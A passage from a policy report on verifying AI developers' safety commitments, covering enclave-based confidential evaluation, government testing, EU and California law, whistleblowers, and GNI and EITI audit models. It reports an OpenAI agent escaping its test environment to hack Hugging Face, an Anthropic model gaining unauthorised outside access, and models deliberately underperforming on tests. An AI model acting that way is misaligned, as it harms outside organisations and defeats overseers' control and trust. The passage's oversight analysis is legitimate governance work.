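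Their enclave was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches its prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. The 500,000-token test in the example would still cost only $29, but it would take three days. An enclave on a GPU should be much cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of about five times, while NVIDIA puts the slowdown on its H100 chip at less than 5%.

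### The Gemini pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. It took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for data transfer and computing. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

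Google announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI is an audit research institute led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. Google could see neither the evaluators' questions nor the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software for the exchange. OpenMined is also working with NIST, the American standards agency, on evaluations that use sensitive data.

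The pilot showed that a leading company will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test, but not that Google had kept a safety commitment. The model had been on general sale for about a year, and nobody published a score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them themselves, so the enclave's signature could not be used to verify the grades. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a short program can mark them inside the enclave.

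Trask and colleagues acknowledge technical gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it kept to the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation that helped confirm the cloud was secure. An evaluator that seriously distrusted Google would want someone else to handle at least the attestation.

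Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and rules against logging have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. An enclave is most useful when a contract isn't enough, for example when a government's questions contain classified information.

### The full example

With commitments and an enclave, the company could prove its claim in six steps:

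1. By 5 May, the company has logged its commitments to the test plan and the weights, and the evaluator has logged its commitment to the questions.
2. On 10 May, an enclave starts with software that both sides have approved, and each side checks the attestation.
3. The company sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The enclave confirms that both match the commitments.
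4. The enclave runs the test, and the model gets 410 questions right. The enclave signs a record that contains the commitments, a fingerprint of the code and the result "below 55%". It then deletes the data and shuts down.
5. On 11 May, the evaluator puts the signed record in the public log.
6. From 1 June, the company runs the public version in enclaves that refuse to start unless the weights match the same commitment. Users' software can check this.

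The log's date and the public release date show that the test came first. The last step connects the tested model to the one people use.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | That its model passed, and roughly how long the test was | The questions |
| Evaluator | That the model passed, and any code the company chose to show | The weights |
| Public | That the released model passed a test with a known fingerprint before release | The weights, the questions and the exact score |
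| Cloud operator | When the test ran and how much computing it used | The weights, the questions and the answers |

The plan has to limit the number of attempts, and the log has to include every one. Suppose a model is slightly too capable, but its answers vary enough that it passes one time in ten. A company that could secretly run the test ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one pass it could publish. Repeated runs can also leak the score, because ten yes-or-no answers at well-chosen thresholds are enough to work out an exact score out of 1,000.

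### What the proof leaves open

Without the last step, the proof doesn't cover the model in use, so the company could test one model and release another. Running every copy in an enclave would be difficult for a company with hundreds of millions of users. South and colleagues suggest a less demanding check, in which users challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from the committed model. If the company used a different model for 1% of its answers, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of detecting it. The company would have to keep a record of each answer until the deadline for challenging it had passed.

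Even an honest company would find it hard to keep the fingerprints matching, because developers often update their models and any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, whether or not it affects safety. The company would then have to repeat the test or explain the change. Comparing fingerprints also wouldn't detect a relaxed filter or a new tool, since neither changes the weights.

The proof also can't show that the test was any good. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the questions are secret, the public can't judge whether they were too easy and has to rely on the evaluator's reputation or on a second expert who has read them. A model might also do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or it deliberately underperformed.

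A model compressed to fit in an enclave can score under a limit that the full model exceeds. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed version scored 58.9%, although it ran on a GPU that also let it take in more text at once. With a limit of 55%, the enclave would have correctly certified that the compressed model passed, but the full model would have failed.

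Cryptography and secure hardware also can't show that staff followed a governance process. A company can cryptographically commit to the minutes of a safety meeting and later prove that it hasn't rewritten them, but the minutes may have been false from the start. Finding out whether managers read the risk report before approving the release requires interviews. A proof covers only the models that the company chose to commit to, so it can't rule out a secret one.

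Each tool depends on its own assumptions. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to have solved, and enclave security depends on hardware that can have flaws.

### Which Seoul commitments could these tools cover today?

Size is the main technical restriction. The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips, even at one byte per parameter, and Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work. They add that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. For a model that fits on one GPU, the tools could cover parts of the Seoul pledge:

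| Seoul commitment | What the tools could show today | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | A particular model took a particular test by a certain date | That the test covered the right risks |
| II. Set thresholds | The company fixed its threshold before the test, and the score was below it | That the threshold was sensible |
| III. Apply safeguards | How the model did with its filters on, if the enclave ran both | That the weights are safe from theft |
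| IV. Hold back a model that is too dangerous | The released model passed its test | That the company has no undisclosed model above the threshold |
| V. Keep investing in safety | Nothing useful | Whether the investment was adequate |
| VI. Internal accountability | A document existed by a certain date | That anyone acted on it |
| VII. Public transparency | A checkable result, without the sensitive details | That the company published everything it should have |
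| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | An outside evaluator took part in a particular test, if it signs the record | How much influence the evaluator had |

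## What do government testers, regulators and whistleblowers add?

Governments can sometimes find out what cryptography can't prove, because companies will show officials information they won't publish, and some laws let officials demand it. Employees may already have this information.

### Testing by government institutes

The American government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on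 models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do, not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the questions can draw on weapons knowledge that most private evaluators don't have access to.

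The public learns much less, since NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results. Government testers can publish more, as the American and British institutes did in late 2024 when they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British AI Security Institute also depends on companies giving it access voluntarily.

These tests produce evidence about a model, while most summit commitments concern what a company does. Suppose CAISI tests a model in April and finds that it gives little help with biological weapons, and the company releases it in May. The result doesn't show that the company made its own assessment, that its managers saw it, or that the model's weights are safe from theft. A company could also have kept its promises even if its model did alarmingly well when tested without safeguards, provided the safeguards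 on the public version brought the risk below the company's threshold.

The institutes do have one very useful record, the date they received each model. A one-line statement from the American institute, CAISI, would have settled whether the US government had Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. But a tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason not to embarrass a company that could withdraw it. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, which is a different job from inspecting companies.

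### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties overlap with the Seoul commitments on risk, but the AI Office enforces the Act, not the commitments.

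Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, would fall into that group.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for source code, model weights, and the ability to inspect and change a system's state while it runs. The Commission's access can match that of the company's own employees. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but by invitation. The Commission can also make a company switch off logging that would track its access, which helps keep test questions secret from the developer.

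The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both have agreements with OpenAI, though such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may not disclose business secrets from the documents it obtains, except under the rules that let an accused company defend itself. That company gets redacted copies of the documents cited against it. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, but they can't share its contents with the company. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, the Commission must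 be told promptly.

According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission should weigh, for each document, the company's need to see it against the harm that disclosure would do to whoever supplied it. Seoul commitment VII calls for a similar balance, but there the company decides, whereas here an official does. Access is meant to give the company a fair defence and does not give the public a right to see the file.

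### The first EU cases

In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

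Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a legal power to demand information stops the company from deciding when it has handed over enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

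The cases may fail because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. The voluntary pledges are clearer on this point. The Paris Call's promise on shutdown explicitly covers training and internal use, and the Seoul text covers risk assessment during training.

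### California's law on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to enforcing a summit promise. Since January 2026, it has required large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has banned misleading statements about compliance. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Seoul signatories covered by the law can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks. However, companies still write these frameworks themselves, so a company can limit its duties by writing a weak one.

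SB 53 also lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Seoul commitment VII requires neither the explanation nor the retention. Retention matters most, because an investigator who becomes suspicious in 2028 can still ask for what the company redacted in 2026.

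Opinions differ on how much checking California's SB 53 provides. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right that the law lacks routine checks, so a company that quietly ignores its framework may never hear from the state. Ziosi also accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate.

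The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). For the smallest company the law covers, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about fifteen times as much.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

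The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, the group behind the Seoul Commitment Tracker, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level.

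OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called its wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

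Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

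Part of this dispute is about what the framework means, which anyone can judge by reading it, without secret evidence. A company that finds its own rule unclear should fix the wording before relying on the more convenient reading. The part about autonomy depends on internal records, such as the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's assessment of them. The attorney general could demand those records, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public can't tell whether anyone has examined them.

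California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law generally requires companies to report a loss of control within 15 days if it leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate new models.

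OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, until it had stronger security. That resembles what companies agreed to do under Seoul commitment IV. But this is OpenAI's own account, and a checker would want to know which work stopped, when, and who allowed it to resume.

### Will the state laws survive?

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Congress could override all three states' laws. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. President Trump had already ordered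 the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal suit against SB 53 appears to have followed.

A federal law that replaced California's SB 53 would do more for verification if it kept the duty to follow a published framework and added regular inspections. If it only required disclosure, it would remove that duty, which is the most useful part of SB 53.

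### When a safety promise is a deceptive claim

American consumer law may apply to promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

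A broken summit pledge is a harder case because few people choose a chatbot because its developer signed a pledge in Seoul, and a vague promise about the future is difficult to prove false. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it advertises that it assesses every model before release, since that is a factual claim about its current conduct and business customers may rely on it.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging among other things that the company misrepresented the safety of its products in breach of state consumer law, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues* (2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power over four years to controlling AI smarter than people. The state alleges that the company devoted 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's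 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

That promise resembles the Seoul promise to keep investing in safety, although it was not a summit commitment. If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, Florida could seek OpenAI's records of how it used its computers. Courts can keep trade secrets in such records out of public view.

States can also demand documents before they sue. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In August, Alabama issued its own subpoena over the Hugging Face hack, and California followed at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

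When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which retells a Politico report. Such an agreement makes a promise binding without a new law, but a regulator can get one only when the company needs its approval for something.

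### The proposal at Evian

All of these laws would work better with an agreed standard for what counts as a proper risk assessment. On 17 June 2026, AI executives joined the G7 leaders in Evian, France, and proposed a body to write such standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted it to be "U.S.-led" and to cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

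Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and compliance should be mandatory. Brookings warns that if the body dealt only with technical questions, companies would appear accountable without being so.

Finance offers two precedents for enforcing common standards. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it can blacklist countries that don't comply. After the 2008 financial crisis, national regulators enforced the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Basel is the more useful model for AI companies because regulators who already had power over each bank made a common standard binding.

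Brookings focuses mainly on competition and access to AI infrastructure, so its standards might not cover dangerous capabilities unless governments added them. The Paris Call lists the Evian meeting as part of its groundwork and promises common technical standards, but it doesn't create the body that Hassabis proposed.

### What insiders can reveal

A company can have complete test records even if it decided to release the model before anyone ran the tests. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week. It quotes an employee as saying that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before it signed the Seoul commitments, so the account, even if accurate, shows no breach of them. But a checker would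 want to know if a company had decided on a later release in this way, and no risk report would mention it.

One employee's account isn't proof, since the speaker may have seen only part of the process or have a grievance. It does tell an investigator which records to ask for. California and the EU both protect people who come forward, but on different terms:

| | California (SB 53) | European Union |
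|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Anyone with a professional connection to the developer |
| What they can report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Where | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish, in any EU language |
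| What they hear back | Monthly updates, if they use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide | Receipt within seven working days; feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| If the employer retaliates | A court order to stop it, and legal fees | Protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive |

In the EU, people who make reports under the AI Act have legal protection against retaliation only from 2 August 2026, according to the law journal eucrim. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an anonymous inbox that lets officials ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are.

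California's narrower definition leaves out many useful witnesses. An engineer who happened to see an approval dated after the release would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The limited remedies are also a weakness, because a court order does little for someone whose career in a small industry is already over.

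Neither system covers a broken summit pledge as such. An employee in California can report that a company ignored its published framework, because SB 53 makes ignoring it illegal. No such law backs the New Delhi promise on usage data, so an employee who knew the published figures were false might have no protected way to report it.

In the Paris Call, as published on Government.nl, governments promise "secure and confidential channels" for people who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. Developers only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect their researchers. The United States didn't sign, so the promise doesn't help an OpenAI or Anthropic employee in San Francisco unless another government is willing to take their report and able to protect them.

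Non-disclosure agreements also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the article appeared. SB 53 bars contracts that stop the employees it covers from making protected reports, and the EU directive doesn't let employers use contracts to waive its protections. But SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, so an employee who sends the same document to a journalist or the publisher of a report card takes a much greater risk.

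Official summaries will not make up for that either. From January 2027, California must publish yearly figures on safety incidents and employee reports, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Readers may learn how many reports employees made, but not which companies they concerned.

### Can governments be trusted with this?

Companies may gain influence over the officials who oversee them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. People also move between companies and government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that handles incident reports. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and the EU's rules on recent contracts address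 only part of the problem. Having several regulators helps more, because a company would find it difficult to win over all of them. For example, the European Commission, California and Alabama are all asking OpenAI about the same hack.

Sharing secrets with officials creates another way for the secrets to leak. The European Commission has to assess an expert's security before appointing them, and testers can work on the company's own systems so that the model weights never leave. But if the Commission makes a company switch off its logs to protect the test questions, the company loses a record it could have used to trace a leak.

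Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" against smaller rivals, who can't afford the staff and monitoring. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53's revenue threshold currently spares small developers, but it also misses any small company with a dangerous model. Most of the expense is in the safeguards rather than in proving that they exist; keeping a dated copy of a risk assessment for five years, for example, costs almost nothing.

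Regulators have the most difficulty with foreign companies. The EU can fine an American or Chinese developer based on its worldwide turnover, and in urgent cases can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. This gives it strong leverage over companies that want European customers, but much less over those that don't sell there or that use their most capable models only internally. China's government is best placed to demand Zhipu's records, but the Seoul text doesn't oblige it to share what it finds with anyone else.

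## How could a summit report card use confidential evidence?

No government can demand records from every company that signed a summit pledge. A report card covering all of them would therefore depend on companies voluntarily opening some of their records. Technology companies already do this for promises about privacy and free expression, and oil and mining companies do something similar for their payments to governments.

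### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, brings together technology and telecoms companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Member companies promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when a government tells them to hand over data, remove content or restrict a service. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes how outsiders check whether companies keep this promise.

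A company assesses itself after its first year of membership, and an outside assessor then examines it every two or three years. GNI accredits and trains the assessors. The company picks an assessor from the approved list, then negotiates and pays the fee. If another member doubts the assessor's independence, GNI's board decides by majority vote.

The assessor reviews the company's policies, then looks at how it handled particular cases, usually eight. About half concern government demands, and at least two should show how the company checked for human rights risks in advance. Members from outside the industry propose cases. The company and the assessor choose the final cases, but the assessor has to list every rejected proposal and give the reason. This makes it harder for a company to present only its best work.

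For each case, the assessor reads original documents and interviews the people who made the decisions. The company may write the first draft of the report, which the assessor verifies. The company may withhold material because of legal privilege, contracts, users' privacy or competition, but it must describe the withheld material as specifically as it can. Assessors must state in the report whether they had sufficient access. Before anyone else at GNI sees the report, the company reviews it twice and can remove confidential information.

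A task force of GNI members, not the assessor, decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles, with improvement over time. Before voting, the task force reads the report through a secure portal that doesn't let them download or print it, and spends at least an hour questioning the company and the assessor. The company under review can't vote. A finding needs the votes of two thirds of the task force and at least half of each group of members.

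The toolkit's sample voting sheet lists six members from companies, three from NGOs, two academics and one investor. With this makeup, the six companies would also need the votes of two NGO members, one academic and the investor to clear a fellow company. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* confirms that its board makes the final decision. If an assessment finds a problem, the company must write a plan to fix it, and the board can put a company that falls short under special review for at least 120 days.

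The public sees very little of this. GNI publishes its verdict on each company and some general lessons, and the company can keep any non-public information out. Within about six months, the company publishes its own account in any format. If it announces its result before the round of assessments is finished, under the toolkit it should avoid words like "compliance" and "pass".

### Nineteen good verdicts out of nineteen

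GNI's first assessments, published in January 2014, found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. The next round found Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. The Global Network Initiative's *2021/2022 Company Assessments* lists eleven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the board found that all of them were making good-faith efforts. All 19 verdicts in these three rounds were favourable. A 2018/19 round, not counted here, included another eleven assessments.

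Companies that expect to do badly can stay out of GNI, so the members may well deserve these results. But a verdict that never varies doesn't help readers tell members apart. The standard is also lenient, because a company can make a good faith effort and still hand over data it should have protected.

Access to evidence was a problem from the start. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies' claims of legal privilege limited what assessors could see. A few months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had resigned from GNI after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. The foundation objected that the law kept member companies from telling GNI about this surveillance. An assessor could have followed the whole procedure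 and still missed the most important government demands of the period.

Another weakness of GNI's voting arrangement is that the voters have read only what the company allowed into the report, while the assessor, who has seen more, has no vote. This may suit a broad judgement about good faith, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a company finished a test before releasing a model, because the person who read the log can answer that directly.

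Still, Google, Meta and Microsoft can't easily argue that a similar confidential review of AI safety would be unworkable. All three signed the Seoul commitments, and through GNI they have repeatedly let outsiders examine records about some of their most sensitive dealings with governments.

### Comparing two sets of books

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) checks a different kind of claim. Governments, companies and campaign groups launched it in 2003 because citizens of many resource-rich countries couldn't find out how much oil, gas and mining companies paid their governments. More than 50 countries now take part, and in each one a group of officials, companies and civil-society organisations runs the process.

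In its classic form, the process works as follows:

1. The national group decides which companies and which payments are large enough to include.
2. Each company reports what it paid, and each government agency separately reports what it received.
3. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the two sets of figures and investigates any large differences.
4. The national group publishes the figures, together with the differences that nobody could explain.

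Suppose a mining company reports paying $50 million in royalties and the tax office reports receiving $46 million. The administrator might find that the company paid the other $4 million on 30 December and the tax office recorded it in January. If there is no such explanation, either the company has overstated its payments or money has gone missing, and the public now knows which discrepancy to investigate.

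Comparing the two sets of books doesn't show whether the company sold its ore too cheaply to a subsidiary and so owed less in royalties, because the books would still match. It also doesn't show how the government spent the money.

Evaluations have found much the same pattern. *Achievements and Strategic Options* (2011), by the consultancy Scanteam, credited the EITI with more transparency but found little sign of wider effects on society. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool and colleagues, 2016) studied the first 16 countries to meet the EITI's rules. On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better than they had before, or than other countries did. *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) reviewed earlier evaluations and concluded that the EITI had established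 itself and set a standard for reporting, but that evidence of better development was weak. Countries choose to join, often during other reforms, so none of these comparisons isolates the EITI's effect very well.

The EITI's treatment of secrecy is more encouraging. At first, countries could publish totals for the whole industry, which hid each company's payments. Since 2013 the rules have required figures for each company, and a later change required them for each project too. Publishing information that companies had once treated as commercially sensitive became routine.

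AI companies' safety records can often be checked against another party's records too. If a company says it gave an outside tester a model on 3 March, the tester knows when the model arrived. Each could send the date to whoever runs the report card without seeing the other's answer. This would take almost no work and reveal no test results, and it would have settled the dispute over when the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wouldn't help with events that only the company witnessed, such as the meeting that approved the release.

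### Proposals for Geneva

On 6 May 2026, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the Swiss communications office BAKOM and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi co-hosted an online workshop, where more than 65 people from five regions discussed the next summit. GNI's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each. They also wanted reviews between summits and some form of independent monitoring.

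Participants discussed GNI and the EITI as models, along with the traffic-light system that some groups use to track the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. GNI helped run the workshop, which may explain its inclusion. The North American group hoped for annual GNI-style reviews eventually but thought a simple tracker might be more achievable at first. The Asian group suggested that anyone who proposes a summit session should name an owner and a review process for each commitment the session produces. Latin American participants wanted enforceable language on human rights, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains.

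Others had asked for something similar. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, criticizes the New Delhi summit because it "did not create enforcement modalities" and calls for measurable indicators. In April, a Swiss consultation collected 55 written submissions and held a roundtable that two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate. Its report, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), recommends a few practical products, such as audit templates, with "a credible follow-up mechanism". Its main recommendations don't specify what would make a mechanism credible.

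In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went much further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could take over a report card but is very unlikely to exist before the June 2027 summit.

### What the Swiss organisers have adopted

The Swiss government has not publicly adopted any of the workshop's three main proposals. Its fullest statement of plans is the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (12 August 2026). It names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. The summit aims to develop partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". The announcement doesn't mention a register,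 a monitor or the pledges from earlier summits. The summit page that BAKOM published two days later doesn't mention them either, although it announces consultations and other preparatory events open to companies, researchers and civil society.

The organisers seem interested in continuity. At the May workshop, BAKOM said it wanted to help carry the summits' results forward and was considering how to make the series more permanent. It also wanted to avoid duplicating other forums. Thomas Schneider, one of the ambassadors who moderated the April roundtable, made the same point in a speech that Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* summarises. A register of company pledges should avoid such duplication, since no existing forum both keeps and checks one.

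In early October, Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit, as Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. A separate motion from Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues would have Switzerland use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement. The government opposes the motion but partly shares their concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

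The cross-party effort has gone better, and the government now recommends accepting a motion from all the parliamentary groups that asks for more ambition and money, according to *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs the motion, wants Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent testing centre for AI. The institute could be a useful reviewer, but his column doesn't propose checking what companies have already promised.

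The midpoint between the New Delhi and Geneva summits passed in October 2026, apparently without a review. A register of existing pledges, with verdicts based on public documents, would still be feasible by June. Confidential reviews of every signatory would take too long, but one or two companies could volunteer for a trial.

### A worked example

Marrowby AI is an invented company that has signed the Seoul, New Delhi and Paris pledges. The card covers eight of its commitments and the five models it released between May 2026 and April 2027. Staff at the organisation that runs the card checked the public evidence, and outside reviewers read the confidential records.

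| Commitment | Type of evidence | Reviewer | Verdict | Confidence | Reason for secrecy |
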